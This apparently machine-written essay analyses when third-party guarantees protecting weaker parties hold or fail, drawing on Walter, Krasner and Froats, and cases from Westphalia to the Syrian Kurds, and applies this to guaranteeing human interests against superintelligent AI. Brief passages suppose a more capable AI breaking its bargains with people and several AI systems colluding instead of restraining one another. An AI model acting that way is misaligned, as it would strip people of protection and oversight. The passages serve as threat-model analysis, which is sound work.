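# When Third-Party Guarantees of Weaker Parties Hold or Fail, and Who Could Guarantee Human Interests Against Superintelligent AI

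## What a third-party guarantee is

A third-party guarantee is a promise by an outsider to make a stronger party keep its commitments to a weaker one. Governments have given such promises for centuries, often on behalf of people living under another government. Cronin (2003), in *Institutions for the Common Good*, found commitments to protect groups inside states in every major diplomatic settlement since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. These commitments covered Catholic and Protestant minorities in 1648, Europe's ruling dynasties after 1815, and national minorities after the First World War, whose treaties the League of Nations undertook to enforce. In recent decades outsiders have mostly guaranteed the peace agreements that end civil wars.

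In a hypothetical case, highlanders have fought their country's government for ten years. They agree to hand in their weapons, and the government agrees to let them run their own schools and courts. A neighbouring state promises to act against the government if it breaks its word. The highlanders are the weaker party, whose rights or safety the guarantee is meant to protect. The government is the stronger party, which has promised to respect the highlanders and could gain from breaking that promise. The neighbouring state is the guarantor.

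### The commitment problem

The highlanders may want the neighbour's promise even if they think the government is sincere. Walter (1997) explained why in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*.

During a war, each side can respond to a broken truce by fighting on. This is still true after a war between states, because both armies withdraw behind their own borders and a state whose opponent cheats is roughly where it was before it signed. But a civil war has to end with one government and one army, so at some point the rebels must give up their separate forces. They can then neither punish a breach nor survive an attack, and the government has more to gain from breaking the agreement than when it signed. Both sides can foresee this, so the rebels discount the government's promise even when the government makes it in good faith. They refuse to sign, or they sign and go back to war at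 the first small violation. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make its promise believable because it will gain from breaking it later.

Walter thinks that disarming in small, matched steps does not solve the problem, because it only postpones the moment when a group can no longer defend itself, and the opponent can wait for that moment. A plan that is 95 per cent safe may still be too dangerous for a group that faces destruction in the remaining 5 per cent of cases. New joint institutions do not provide the missing protection either, because they are untested and their staff are former government and rebel officials.

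An outside guarantor can change whether the stronger party benefits from breaking the terms. Let *G* be what the stronger party gains from a breach, *L* the loss the guarantor would inflict in return, and *p* the stronger party's estimate of the probability that the guarantor will act. Once the weaker party has disarmed, the stronger party benefits from a breach whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. The guarantor makes the stronger party's promise to keep the terms believable by raising *p* × *L* above *G*. Walter makes this argument without symbols, but writing it this way makes it clear that even a very large army does not deter a breach if the stronger party doesn't expect the guarantor to use it.

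Rebels have acted as if they understood this. In Sudan, the Anya Nya rebels delayed signing the Addis Ababa agreement until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA refused to start demobilising until a UN force of 12,000 was in place. Walter, who tested the theory against forty-one civil wars, adds that a guarantee will not end a war that the combatants would rather keep fighting.

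Walter's argument concerns two armed sides that disarm together, and a guarantor who may be able to leave once a new government and a national army exist. Many groups that outsiders have promised to protect, such as religious minorities, had no army to give up. Their vulnerability has no natural end, so their guarantor has to stay interested in protecting them for much longer.

### Arrangements that resemble a guarantee

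The standard legal definition predates the work on civil wars. Oppenheim (1912), in *International Law. A Treatise*, describes a guarantee treaty as one in which a party promises to "do what is in its power to secure a certain object" for another. The object may be a territory, a debt, a royal succession, a country's neutrality, or the fulfilment of a treaty between others. Guarantees of promises between two other parties, like the one to the highlanders, are of this last kind.

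In an alliance, the members promise to defend each other against attack or to attack together. The highlanders' guarantor has promised to help them against their own government if it breaks a stated set of terms, and owes them nothing if a foreign army invades. A mediator helps the parties find terms and can leave when they sign, which is when the guarantor's work begins. One state may do both jobs, but Walter distinguishes them and treats skilled mediation as a rival explanation for why some civil wars end in a settlement. A two-party promise has no outsider to enforce it, so it depends on goodwill and on what each side can still do to the other. The highlanders lose most of their power to act against the government when they give up their rifles.

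A unilateral claim to protect a group is harder to tell from a guarantee, and historically it has done more harm. An outsider announces that it will protect the group, although the stronger party has promised nothing. French kings made such pledges to Christians in parts of the Islamic world from the thirteenth century onward. Krasner and Froats (1996), in *The Westphalian Model and Minority-Rights Guarantees in Europe*, write that the European pledges to Christians under Ottoman rule were often empty while the empire was strong. When it weakened, the European powers extracted treaty rights from it. A treaty of 1774 gave the Russian ambassador standing to represent all Christians there. The powers used these rights when it suited their other purposes, which made the empire less stable.

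Modern practice limits such claims. In 2008, the High Commissioner on National Minorities of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) issued recommendations stressing that international law forbids a state with ties to a minority abroad to intervene unilaterally, or to exercise jurisdiction over another state's citizens without that state's consent, except in limited areas such as education. The OSCE's *National minorities in inter-State relations* assigns primary responsibility for protecting a minority to the state in which it lives.

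Some treaties look like guarantees but commit the parties to very little. In 1907 France and Britain each exchanged declarations with Spain about preserving the status quo in the Mediterranean. In each exchange, both governments declared that this was their policy, but promised only to communicate with each other if something threatened to change it. Oppenheim calls these pseudo-guarantees and says they have great political value but scarcely any legal importance.

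### One guarantor or several

When more than one state guarantees the same terms, the type of guarantee determines who must act if the others do not. Under an individual guarantee (lawyers say "several"), each guarantor has its own duty to act. Under a collective guarantee, the guarantors have that duty as a group. A joint guarantee, in the sense of "jointly and severally", creates both duties.

In May 1867 the European powers, at Prussia's insistence, put Luxembourg's neutrality under a collective guarantee, which became the test of what "collective" means. According to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, the prime minister, Lord Derby, told the House of Lords on 4 July that such a guarantee depends on all the signatories acting together, and that no single power has to enforce it by arms. If one of them invaded Luxembourg, each of the others could decide for itself what to do.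 Lord Houghton had already objected that the only states likely to invade Luxembourg had signed the treaty, so on the government's reading the guarantee would lapse in the case for which it existed. Earl Russell reported that people in Prussia were saying it was no use to sign a treaty with England.

Derby had a good argument from precedent. In March 1856 seven powers guaranteed the Ottoman Empire's integrity "in common". About two weeks later three of them, Britain, Austria and France, signed a second treaty guaranteeing the same thing "jointly and severally", which they would hardly have needed if the first had already obliged each of them to fight. Oppenheim agrees with Derby that a single guarantor need not act alone under a collective guarantee. But he holds that when one guarantor breaks the terms, the others must still act against it as a body, and that the minority's duty disappears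 only if the majority joins in the breach.

Clear wording would not have settled everything. By Derby's own account, the five great powers individually guaranteed the settlement between Belgium and Holland in 1831. When Belgium called on them the next year, Prussia, Russia and Austria declined to use force, and France and Britain intervened without them.

### What the guarantor undertakes to do

Guarantees also differ in the work they involve. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, a study of civil-war settlements, sorts them by function:

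- Under a *transparency guarantee* the guarantor watches and verifies. UN observers did this in Angola in 1991.
- Under a *support guarantee* it helps the parties to carry out what they agreed. A later UN mission in Angola, for example, had a mandate to help set up the areas where disarmed fighters would live.
- Under an *enforcement guarantee* it may use force to secure compliance, as the UN mission in Liberia could from 2003.

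As a guarantor moves from watching to helping to enforcing, its costs and risks rise, and so does its likely effect on whether the parties carry out their agreement. Unlike watching and helping, enforcing does not depend on the parties' willingness to comply, although Dwyer counts an operation as a guarantee only if at least one of them asked for it or consented at the start.

Dwyer's narrow definition covers only peace operations that help with dangerous steps such as disarmament, so it excludes a mission that organises elections. Walter counts any explicit or implicit promise by an outside power to protect the adversaries while they carry out the treaty, and grades it by the commitment behind it. A weak guarantee is a leader's public promise to intervene, a moderate one puts at least 500 soldiers on the ground beforehand, and a strong one at least 10,000. Because this scale measures commitment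 rather than what is promised, a bare promise to send an army counts as weak even though it promises enforcement. Many historical guarantees were of this sort.

Dwyer also separates giving a guarantee from fulfilling it. A guarantor gives a guarantee when it authorises an operation, and fulfils it when the operation does its job. Troops may arrive late, in smaller numbers than promised, or with a weaker mandate, and observers may arrive but fail to monitor. The promise itself may bring the parties to negotiate before the operation begins.

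### How rulers come to accept the obligation

A guarantee presupposes that the stronger party has made a promise, and how it came to make that promise affects whether it keeps complying. Krasner and Froats distinguish four ways European and other rulers have accepted obligations toward minorities.

| Mode | How the ruler comes to accept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | The ruler makes a commitment that does not depend on what other signatories do | Human-rights conventions |
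| Contract | The ruler makes a commitment on condition that other rulers keep theirs | The religious clauses of the Peace of Westphalia, 1648 |
| Coercion | Other states threaten the ruler, who must comply or suffer the consequences | Sanctions against South Africa over apartheid |
| Imposition | The ruler, or would-be ruler, has no option but to accept | The minority treaties of new states after the First World War |

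Coercion and imposition have usually produced the most extensive protections for minorities, but these protections have often failed. Krasner and Froats attribute this to timing. The great powers had the most leverage (the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to impose a loss on it) before they recognised a new state. Recognition is hard to take back, so afterwards they had only threats, which grew less believable each year, and the new rulers dropped their commitments. The guarantor then faced the same problem as Walter's disarmed rebels, having given up its best leverage.

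Contracts did better because each side kept its leverage. A Protestant prince who mistreated his Catholics had to expect a Catholic prince to do the same to Protestants. In effect, each ruler was guarantor for a minority in the other's territory. But such contracts need rulers with matching interests, and even then they can fail. Krasner and Froats count the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 as one of these contracts, and it did not secure religious peace.

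### Held and failed

A guarantee *held* if the stronger party substantially kept the protected terms while the guarantee was in force, whether or not the guarantor had to intervene. It *failed* if the stronger party broke those terms and nobody restored them. In the early 1990s the UN made similar promises to monitor and verify demobilisation in Angola and Mozambique. Dwyer reports that Mozambique then had peace for over twenty years, while in Angola the parties never carried out the treaty and the war resumed. By these definitions, the Mozambican guarantee held and the Angolan one failed.

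Walter counts a settlement as successful if it ends the war for at least five years, long enough to reach the first general election, and leaves the opposition intact as a bargaining party. That test suits civil wars, but it would overrate a minority treaty that worked for six years and then decayed. Oppenheim thought such decay was normal and that a guarantee, as a rule, has practical value only in its early years, while the original conditions last.

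A harder problem is that when a guarantee deters a violation, there is nothing to observe. If the government never interferes with the highlanders' schools, it may have feared the neighbour, or it may never have wanted to interfere. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) argues that a similar problem lies behind a long dispute over whether deterrent threats ever succeed. States choose which disputes to enter, so the crises scholars can count are a skewed sample. A ruler who takes the guarantor seriously starts no crisis, so the guarantee's success does not appear in the data.

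The opposite error is to credit the guarantor with a peace that would have lasted anyway. Dwyer warns that guarantors may prefer easy cases, though she also cites work by the political scientist Page Fortna on ninety-four civil wars, in which peacekeepers tended to go where peace was harder to keep. It is therefore uncertain whether this selection makes guarantors look more or less effective than they are. The most useful cases are those with independent evidence that the stronger party wanted to break the terms but held back.

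### What makes a guarantor believable

A guarantor's promise is itself only a promise, and the weaker party has to ask why anyone would keep it. Walter sets three requirements.

The guarantor needs a self-interest in upholding the terms, such as old colonial ties, investments, strategic concerns or loyalty to an ally. It also needs enough force to punish whichever side breaks the agreement, and the willingness to use it. Walter says the guarantor should be at least as strong as the violator, and cites Britain in Zimbabwe and Syria in Lebanon. Finally, the guarantor needs to signal its resolve by doing something that an insincere guarantor would find too burdensome. It can station enough troops in advance, put a small force where any attack would hit it, or get its own government's advance approval for further action.

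A guarantor's self-interest is harder to explain when the weaker party is a foreign population. Cronin calls the practice of protecting foreign populations an anomaly, because leaders answer to their own citizens and gain little at home by spending resources on another state's. Cronin argues that states do so to preserve an international order they favour. If that is right, they have a real interest in the order as a whole, but not necessarily a lasting interest in protecting any particular group.

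Walter's requirements all describe the guarantor. Other work gives reasons to consider the weaker party and the enforcement procedures as well. Oppenheim holds that a guarantor's duty begins only when the protected party asks for help, and Krasner and Froats found that international efforts succeed only if they strengthen people inside the country who already want the protections. Five conditions take in all of these factors. The *guarantor's interest* is what the guarantor itself stands to gain if the stronger party keeps the terms, or lose if it breaks them. The *balance of power* is the guarantor's ability, relative to the stronger party's, to make a breach do the stronger party more harm than good. The *weaker party's standing* is its ability to start the protective procedure, speak in it and apply pressure of its own. *Monitoring* is detecting a breach, showing who committed it and reporting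 it in time to act. The *cost of enforcement* is what the guarantor loses by punishing or reversing a breach.

People could be the weaker party in dealings with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, including strategy and persuasion. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that nobody has good reason to trust a party that is gaining power when it promises to honour the present bargain later, and that human leverage may fade as AI grows more capable. If neither the AI's word nor human leverage would be enough to protect human interests, the question is whether any outsider could guarantee them, and on what conditions.

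## The guarantor's interest

The neighbouring state that promised to protect the highlanders may have had any of three reasons. It may care about the highlanders themselves, perhaps because they speak its language. It may want the settlement to last, because another war would send refugees and armed men over its border. Or it may want something from the highlanders, such as a mountain pass or fighters who tie down a common enemy. All three reasons lead to the same promise at the signing, and they lead to different behaviour only later. If protests by the highlanders begin to threaten the settlement, a neighbour that mainly wants it to last may side with the government. If the common enemy collapses, a neighbour that wanted fighters no longer needs the highlanders.

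A guarantor may have an interest in the weaker party's welfare, in the stability of the settlement, or in the weaker party's usefulness, including the value of its territory. An interest in stability has tended to last longest after the agreement is signed, but it protects the weaker party only while mistreating that party would upset the peace.

### Reciprocity after Westphalia

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, set detailed terms for religious minorities in the Holy Roman Empire. According to Krasner and Froats, Catholics in Lutheran states and Lutherans in Catholic ones could worship at home, send their children to schools abroad, join guilds, and bury their dead at the same price as everyone else. A ruler could still order out dissenters who had no right to worship in 1624, but they had five years to sell their goods. In the imperial assembly, Catholics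 and Protestants had to settle religious questions by consensus, so neither side could outvote the other.

Few of the rulers who accepted these terms thought toleration was good in itself, but they often honoured the terms for fear of reprisals against minorities abroad who shared their faith. Such reprisals were easy, since a Protestant prince could punish his own Catholic subjects without sending soldiers across a border. In the earlier inequality, this made *p* high, while *L* depended on how much the violator cared about his fellow believers abroad. The reprisals harmed another minority, who had not violated the terms.

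A dispute in Heidelberg shows reciprocity working. Calvinists and Catholics there shared the Church of the Holy Spirit, with a wall between their sections. In 1718 the Catholic Elector of the Palatinate tore down the wall and claimed the whole building. Protestant rulers, including the king of Prussia, responded by closing Catholic churches in their own lands. Krasner and Froats write that the two camps would have gone to war if the Emperor had not intervened. The Calvinists had their section back by 1720, but their defenders' threats had nearly caused the kind of war that the treaty was meant to prevent, and it took an emperor with his own interest in a peaceful empire to calm the dispute.

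Reciprocity did much less for the Protestants of Salzburg. In 1731 the archbishop who ruled there expelled them, about 20,000 people. He called them rebels and gave those without land eight days to leave. Frederick William I of Prussia threatened reprisals against Catholics in his kingdom, but nobody made the archbishop take the Protestants back. The threat probably meant little to a ruler who wanted a wholly Catholic territory and had no particular tie to Catholics in Prussia. Frederick William, who protested most loudly, also gained from the breach. Plague had killed much of the population of East Prussia, and most of the exiles settled there, which gave him thousands of farmers.

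The religious boundaries of 1648 stayed more or less in place until 1945, but Krasner and Froats are cautious about treating this as strong evidence for reciprocity. German states were more uniform in religion after the war than before it, and few princes converted afterwards, so there may have been less to fight about. The Habsburg emperors, who had refused to extend toleration to most of their own lands, expelled Protestants from Styria and Upper Austria. They tolerated Protestants in Silesia, where the peace gave Lutherans some rights, but also in Hungary, which the peace did not cover, so the treaty cannot be the whole explanation for their tolerance.

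### The Free City of Kraków

Reciprocity gave rulers an interest in people. The three guarantors of Kraków had an interest only in each other.

Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided Poland between them in the eighteenth century. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815 they could not agree on who should have Kraków, so they made it a free and neutral city under their joint protection. They promised to respect its neutrality and never to send in troops on any pretext. In return, the city was not to shelter fugitives from their territories. None of the three wanted Poles to govern themselves. According to Krasner and Froats, the three powers also promised at the congress to give their Polish subjects whatever national institutions each government judged expedient. Russia set up a Polish parliament, but Tsar Nicholas I ended Polish autonomy after a revolt in 1830. France protested, but Britain took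 no significant action because it did not want to make an enemy of Russia.

Kraków's independence lasted somewhat longer because it kept the city out of a rival's hands. But Polish revolutionaries used the city as a refuge and a base, and the three protecting powers began to see its freedom as a danger to them all. Austrian troops occupied it from 1836 to 1841. In February 1846 Polish insurgents seized the city and proclaimed a national government, which lasted nine days. That November the three protectors agreed that Austria should annex it. Britain and France, which had also signed the Vienna settlement, had fallen out over a royal marriage in Spain and did no more than protest separately.

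In 1846 Kraków's protectors wanted a quiet frontier as much as they had in 1815, but the free city had become the main source of trouble on it. The guarantee was also flawed from the start, because the only states likely to violate the city's independence were the ones protecting it. Their distrust of each other protected the city only until they reached an agreement. The same danger would arise if people relied on several AI systems to restrain one another.

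### The United States and the Syrian Kurds

In 2014 the United States began bombing the jihadist group Islamic State (IS) in support of Kurdish fighters defending the Syrian town of Kobani. The fighters belonged to the People's Protection Units (YPG), which became the core of a larger, partly Arab force called the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF). According to The Washington Institute's *After the SDF*, the United States trained the SDF and gave it more than $1 billion. The SDF's political wing came to govern north-eastern Syria. Turkey objected throughout because of the SDF's ties to the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which both Turkey and the United States consider a terrorist group.

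American officials were frank about their interest. Rudaw's *The United States' relations with Rojava after Islamic State* quotes Jonathan Cohen of the State Department, who called the partnership "temporary, transactional and tactical" in May 2017 and added, "We have not promised the YPG anything."

Two years later the United States came much closer to making a promise. By then IS had lost its last territory, and Turkey was threatening to invade. In August 2019 Washington and Ankara agreed on a "security mechanism" along the border. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and partner forces implement security mechanism in northeast Syria* (2019) describes how the SDF destroyed YPG fighting positions, after which the YPG soldiers manning them left the zone. An American general said the arrangement would allow "our regional partners to remain and thrive." On 6 October President Erdoğan told President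 Trump that he was about to invade, and the White House announced that American forces would not be involved. Turkey attacked three days later. In December, according to the news and analysis site EA WorldView, Defence Secretary Mark Esper told a congressional committee that fighting Turkey "was not part of our commitment with the SDF."

On a strict definition, the American partnership with the Kurds was not a guarantee, because neither Turkey nor the Syrian government had made the Kurds a promise for the United States to enforce. American officials had also denied making a promise of their own. Walter's looser definition, which includes implicit promises, comes closer to fitting August 2019, when the Kurds gave up defences at American urging on the understanding that this would keep Turkey out. That left them in the position of Walter's disarmed rebels. The partnership is still a good test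 of how long a stronger party's interest lasts when it depends on the weaker party's usefulness.

The United States kept working with the SDF for almost seven years after IS lost its territory, because the SDF was still guarding thousands of IS prisoners and Washington had no other partner in Syria that it was willing to use. That changed after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa joined the international coalition against IS in late 2025. Months of talks over merging the SDF into the Syrian army produced little, and in January 2026 government forces attacked the SDF. Lister (2026) estimates in *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria* that the SDF lost about 80 per cent of its territory within 24 hours, as its Arab fighters, roughly two-thirds of the force, changed sides.

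The United States did not intervene. Its envoy, Tom Barrack, gave the clearest explanation in a statement on the partnership, which Chatham House's *What recent developments in Syria mean for the Kurds* (2026) dates to 20 January. In the text carried by MTV Lebanon, Barrack said that the SDF's original purpose had "largely expired," because Damascus was now willing and able to take over security, including the IS prisons. By this account, American support continued after the common enemy was defeated and ended when another partner could do the remaining work.

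Some American help continued. *The U.S. Couldn't Prop Up the Kurds Forever* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearWorld, cites reports that American leaders threatened to reimpose sanctions if Syrian forces committed mass violence against Kurds. It also says that American troops fired flares to keep the army out of Kurdish towns, and credits Washington with securing the best terms possible. The terms did improve during January. Under the agreement of 18 January, SDF fighters were to join the army one by one, but a second agreement, on 30 January, let them form three brigades of their own and another for Kobani. The second agreement also provided for Kurdish officials in local and central government and recognised Kurdish school certificates, while Damascus took the oil fields, the border crossings and Qamishli airport. Chatham House concludes that the Kurds still have friends, such as France,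 but no patron able to change their situation decisively.

The January agreement gave the Kurds promises from the stronger party, which they had lacked before. The United States had backed the talks and said it was pressing for safeguards, but it did not commit to enforcing the terms, and it soon withdrew the troops it could have used to enforce them. The European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, reports that American forces completed their withdrawal and handed over their last base on 16 April 2026. Central Command called the withdrawal "conditions-based," according to CSIS's *The United States Withdraws from Syria*.

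On 25 August the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, announced its dissolution (The Straits Times, *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus*, 2026). Sources told Oweis (*How pressure and months of stalling finally brought about the SDF’s dissolution*, 2026) that prolonged American pressure had made it futile for the force to carry on. Kurdish rights were not yet in the constitution that month, according to Aldroubi (*SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved*, 2026). At the start of December Abdi, by then an adviser to the Syrian president, was still working to get them included, according to the Kurdish news agency ANHA (*Abdi*, 2026).

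The two sides are arguing over what the agreement means in practice. McKeever (2026) reports in *This Week in Northern Syria* that by mid-November the education ministry had approved only two of the eight colleges of Rojava University, which the Kurds had founded, and that pro-government counter-protesters had attacked a demonstration over the Kurdish-language curriculum. It is too early to say whether the terms will hold.

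### Guarantors who want too much

The Kurds suffered because their protector no longer had an interest in protecting them. A guarantor with a strong and lasting interest can also do harm, by using the weaker party's rights to justify taking what it wants.

In a 1960 treaty, Turkey, Greece and Britain guaranteed the independence and constitution of Cyprus. If the three could not act together, each could act alone, but only to restore the arrangements set up by the treaty. On 15 July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the Cypriot president. Turkey landed troops five days later, after Britain declined to join in. Up to this point Turkey had a plausible case under the treaty, and Turkish Cypriots, who had suffered serious violence in the 1960s, had good reason to be afraid. But the coup government fell within days. In mid-August Turkey attacked again and took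 more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. Turkish Cypriots in the north were safer as a result, but most Greek Cypriots there lost their homes, and the constitution that Turkey had promised to uphold was never restored.

A 1919 treaty under the League of Nations protected the rights of the three million German speakers in Czechoslovakia. Germany was never their guarantor, so Hitler's demands on their behalf in 1938 were unilateral. His aims are unusually well documented. In March 1938 he agreed with Konrad Henlein, the leader of the Sudeten German party, that Henlein should keep making demands the Czechoslovak government could not accept. A protector that wanted the minority's grievances settled would have had no reason to do this. In May Hitler told his generals in a written directive that he had decided to destroy Czechoslovakia by force. In September Britain, France and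 Italy agreed at Munich that he could have the Sudetenland, and in March 1939 he occupied the rest of the Czech lands, where few Germans lived.

### What the data show about interest and promises

Dwyer's study of 140 internal conflicts between 1989 and 2014 offers a broader check than individual cases, which are easy to pick to suit a theory about interests. Of these conflicts, 94 received no guarantee, 24 had one guarantor, and 22 had several. Dwyer then estimated what made a given state or organisation more likely to offer a guarantee to a given pair of warring parties in a given year.

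One measure of a guarantor's interest was the conflict state's trade as a share of its GDP. For each additional percentage point, the odds of a guarantee rose by about 2 per cent, with the other variables held constant, so a difference of 50 points would multiply the odds by about 2.6. The effect appeared for promises to help carry out or enforce an agreement, but not for promises only to monitor it. That fits the idea that guarantors need a stronger reason to take on more demanding work. However, the variable measures how open the country was to trade in general, so it doesn't show that guarantors were protecting their own trade with it.

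The other measures concerned security. Guarantees were more likely in conflicts with more deaths per year, but when Dwyer separated the guarantors, this effect held for regional organisations and disappeared for individual states. The odds of a regional organisation giving a guarantee were also nearly three times as high when there was fighting across the border from the conflict state. An interest in stability seems to explain these results better than sympathy for the suffering, because the organisations' members would have to deal with refugees and spreading violence.

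Dwyer's results are about whether guarantors make promises, and the models do not measure whether they keep them. The interest that led a guarantor to sign may be gone by the time someone breaks the terms. Interest is also not the only factor in the results. Direct talks between the warring parties multiplied the odds of a guarantee by about 3.5, and a signed peace agreement multiplied them by about 2.9, so guarantors seem to prefer conflicts in which the parties already want to settle.

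### Whether principle can replace interest

This account may be too cynical. Governments sometimes act because their citizens are appalled. A moral commitment ought to last longer than a strategic one, because it doesn't depend on the weaker party being useful.

The nineteenth-century record gives this view little support. When the great powers recognised new Balkan states at the Congress of Berlin in 1878, they required equal rights for all faiths. Krasner and Froats accept that public feeling mattered. Reports of atrocities against Bulgarians had stirred British opinion, and Jewish organisations in Britain and the United States pressed their governments to protest at Romania's treatment of Jews. The governments did so, but only 200 of Romania's 269,000 Jews obtained citizenship, and later laws shut Jews out of secondary and higher education. After massacres of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire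 began in 1894, the Western powers protested again, and in 1909 Britain sent two warships, but the killing continued. Krasner and Froats conclude that the powers would not apply more economic or military pressure unless it suited their strategic interests. The powers had mainly wanted stability in the Balkans, and once the new states existed, good relations with their governments served that aim better than a quarrel over minorities.

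The best evidence that principle can motivate a guarantor comes from Iraq. In the spring of 1991 Saddam Hussein's army crushed a Kurdish revolt, and television audiences saw hundreds of thousands of refugees stranded in the mountains on the Turkish border. The United States, Britain and France had not planned to protect the refugees, but within weeks they sent troops to set up a safe area. American and British aircraft then patrolled northern Iraq until 2003. The Kurds built a regional government under this protection, and it still exists. Public opinion clearly helped start the operation. But it is less clear that public opinion sustained the patrols for twelve years, because Turkey, a NATO ally, did not want the refugees, and the United States and Britain wanted to contain Saddam Hussein anyway.

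Opinion at home also affected American policy in Syria. In December 2018 Trump announced a complete withdrawal, then scaled it back after criticism from both parties in Congress and his own officials. When he stood aside for the Turkish invasion in October 2019, the House of Representatives voted 354 to 60 to condemn the decision. Trump imposed sanctions on Turkish ministries five days after the attack began, and Turkey agreed to a ceasefire three days after that. But the deal let Turkish troops keep part of the border area and required Kurdish fighters to leave it, and Trump lifted the sanctions within the month.

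Public feeling, then, when it has worked at all, has mostly worked against mass killing and flight, which are visible and which a government can sometimes stop with a short operation or a threat of sanctions. But a guarantee usually also covers more ordinary matters that few voters in another country will ever hear about, such as a ministry's delay in deciding on six colleges of a university.

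## The balance of power

A neighbour that wants to protect the highlanders also needs the means. Even an army twice the size of the government's is no help if the one road over the mountains is under snow until April. Most of the neighbour's soldiers may be on another frontier, or the government may have spent ten years of oil money on artillery since it signed.

The balance of power therefore depends on three quantities. *Local strength* is the force the guarantor can bring to the place of the breach in time to matter, compared with what the stronger party has there. *Spare strength* is what the guarantor has left after meeting its other commitments. *Drift* is the change in both since the guarantee was signed. In the earlier inequality, local strength mostly affects *L*, the loss the stronger party would suffer, and spare strength mostly affects *p*, because a guarantor busy elsewhere is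 less likely to act. A guarantor's total wealth or the size of its army may be a poor guide to any of the three quantities.

### Belgium in 1870 and 1914

In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and neutrality. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, both armies stayed out of Belgium. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, while the same treaty was still in force.

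At the start of the 1870 war, France and Prussia each promised to respect Belgium's neutrality, but considered themselves released if the other entered first. According to Hansard for 8 August 1870, the prime minister, William Gladstone, told the Commons that his government had offered both countries an identical treaty to cover that case. If either army entered Belgium, Britain would join the other in defending Belgium by force, but would not have to take part in the rest of the war. The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia* is dated 9 August, and France signed two days later.

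Some members thought the new treaty unnecessary. One, Bernal Osborne, mocked the idea of fighting on homoeopathic principles and asked what would happen if both belligerents invaded. Gladstone replied mostly in terms of power (Hansard, 10 August). Under the 1839 treaty, he said, Britain would have had to act "without any stipulated assurance of being supported", whereas now it was sure of a strong partner. He admitted that he was trusting the two belligerents not to combine. A draft treaty under which Prussia would have let France take Belgium had come to light two weeks earlier, but he thought a combination much less likely now that Prussia had signed Britain's treaty and France had agreed to sign it.

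Britain was in effect relying on another country's army for its strength on the ground. The historian B. H. Abbott, in a passage reprinted by Bloomsbury, judged that Britain lacked the military means to prevent the war itself. But an invader of Belgium would have met an enemy army already in the field, backed by the British navy.

Gladstone deserves limited credit, because Prussia had little to gain from breaching Belgian neutrality. Grawe (2021) points out in *An Unimportant Obstacle?*, a study of German planning, that France had not fortified its border with Germany. The Prussian chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, never thought of sending his troops through Belgium.

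By 1914 the gain was much larger. France had built a line of fortresses along its eastern border, and Germany expected to fight Russia at the same time. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein 2021) describes the plan that Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of staff, left his successor in 1905. German armies would go around the fortresses, destroy the French army in about forty days and then turn east. Germany's generals saw no quick way around the fortresses except through Belgium.

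The guarantee had deterred them for a while. Schlieffen began to discuss a march through Belgium in 1891 but, Grawe reports, at first rejected it because of Britain's position. He returned to the idea when relations with Britain worsened from 1896. As long as Germany could hope to keep Britain neutral, invading Belgium put that neutrality at risk. That hope had faded by December 1912. German History in Documents and Images' *The “War Council” (December 1912)* records that the German ambassador in London reported a British minister's warning that month that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. The *L* in the inequality includes only losses that the breach itself would cause, so Germany gained little by sparing Belgium if Britain was going to fight for France anyway.

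Early in 1913 Moltke's nephew, by then chief of staff himself, accepted that marching through Belgium would bring Britain into the war, and judged that British neutrality was not worth giving up the march. He decided this with some reluctance. In 1909 he had sent an officer to see whether the army could break through the French fortresses instead, and in the winter of 1913–14 he used a war game to test a campaign that avoided Belgium, but neither gave him an alternative.

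He also thought little of the British army, and the force Britain could send to Belgium was indeed small. Draper (2019), in *‘Are We Ready?’*, puts it at four to six divisions and one of cavalry. In secret talks in 1906, British and Belgian officers considered a German attack that would reach the fortresses of Liège and Namur by the tenth day. The British had to land in France by the sixth day to be of use there. The talks produced no binding agreement. When the British tried again in 1912, Belgian officials resented the suggestion that British troops might enter before the Germans did, and declined to cooperate. Belgium mobilised about 190,000 men in 1914, but Draper counts only 14,000 of them as true regulars.

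Moltke knew that Britain was much stronger at sea. He left the Netherlands out of the invasion so that Germany could keep trading through Dutch ports during a blockade. But a blockade takes years to work, and the plan was to defeat France in weeks. Moltke privately doubted that the war would be short, but saw no better way to win it.

The National Archives suggests that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, probably underestimated Britain's commitment to the treaty, which he called a "scrap of paper". Unlike the generals, who put *L* too low, he seems to have put *p* too low.

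Germany invaded Belgium on 4 August 1914, and Britain declared war the same day. Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years, and the peace settlement ended Belgian neutrality instead of restoring it. The guarantee of neutrality therefore failed even though Britain honoured it and suffered enormous losses. Britain had enough power to help win a long war, but it had too few forces in Belgium in the first weeks to prevent the occupation.

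### Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region within Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders. Its Armenian majority had run an unrecognised state there since the early 1990s. In a 44-day war in the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan, with Turkish support, retook much of the territory the Armenians held. Its forces stopped just short of the region's capital when the leaders of Russia, Azerbaijan and Armenia signed a ceasefire statement on the night of 9 November.

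Under the statement, Armenian troops withdrew and Russia sent 1,960 soldiers with small arms, 90 armoured personnel carriers and 380 other vehicles. The soldiers were to stand along the front line and control the Lachin corridor, the road linking the region to Armenia. Their term was five years, renewable unless one of the parties objected. Azerbaijan promised to guarantee safe passage along the road. The statement did not say what the peacekeepers should do if someone broke the terms, and the three governments never agreed on a detailed mandate. On Walter's scale this was a moderate guarantee. Many Armenians still trusted it, and tens of thousands who had fled the fighting came back.

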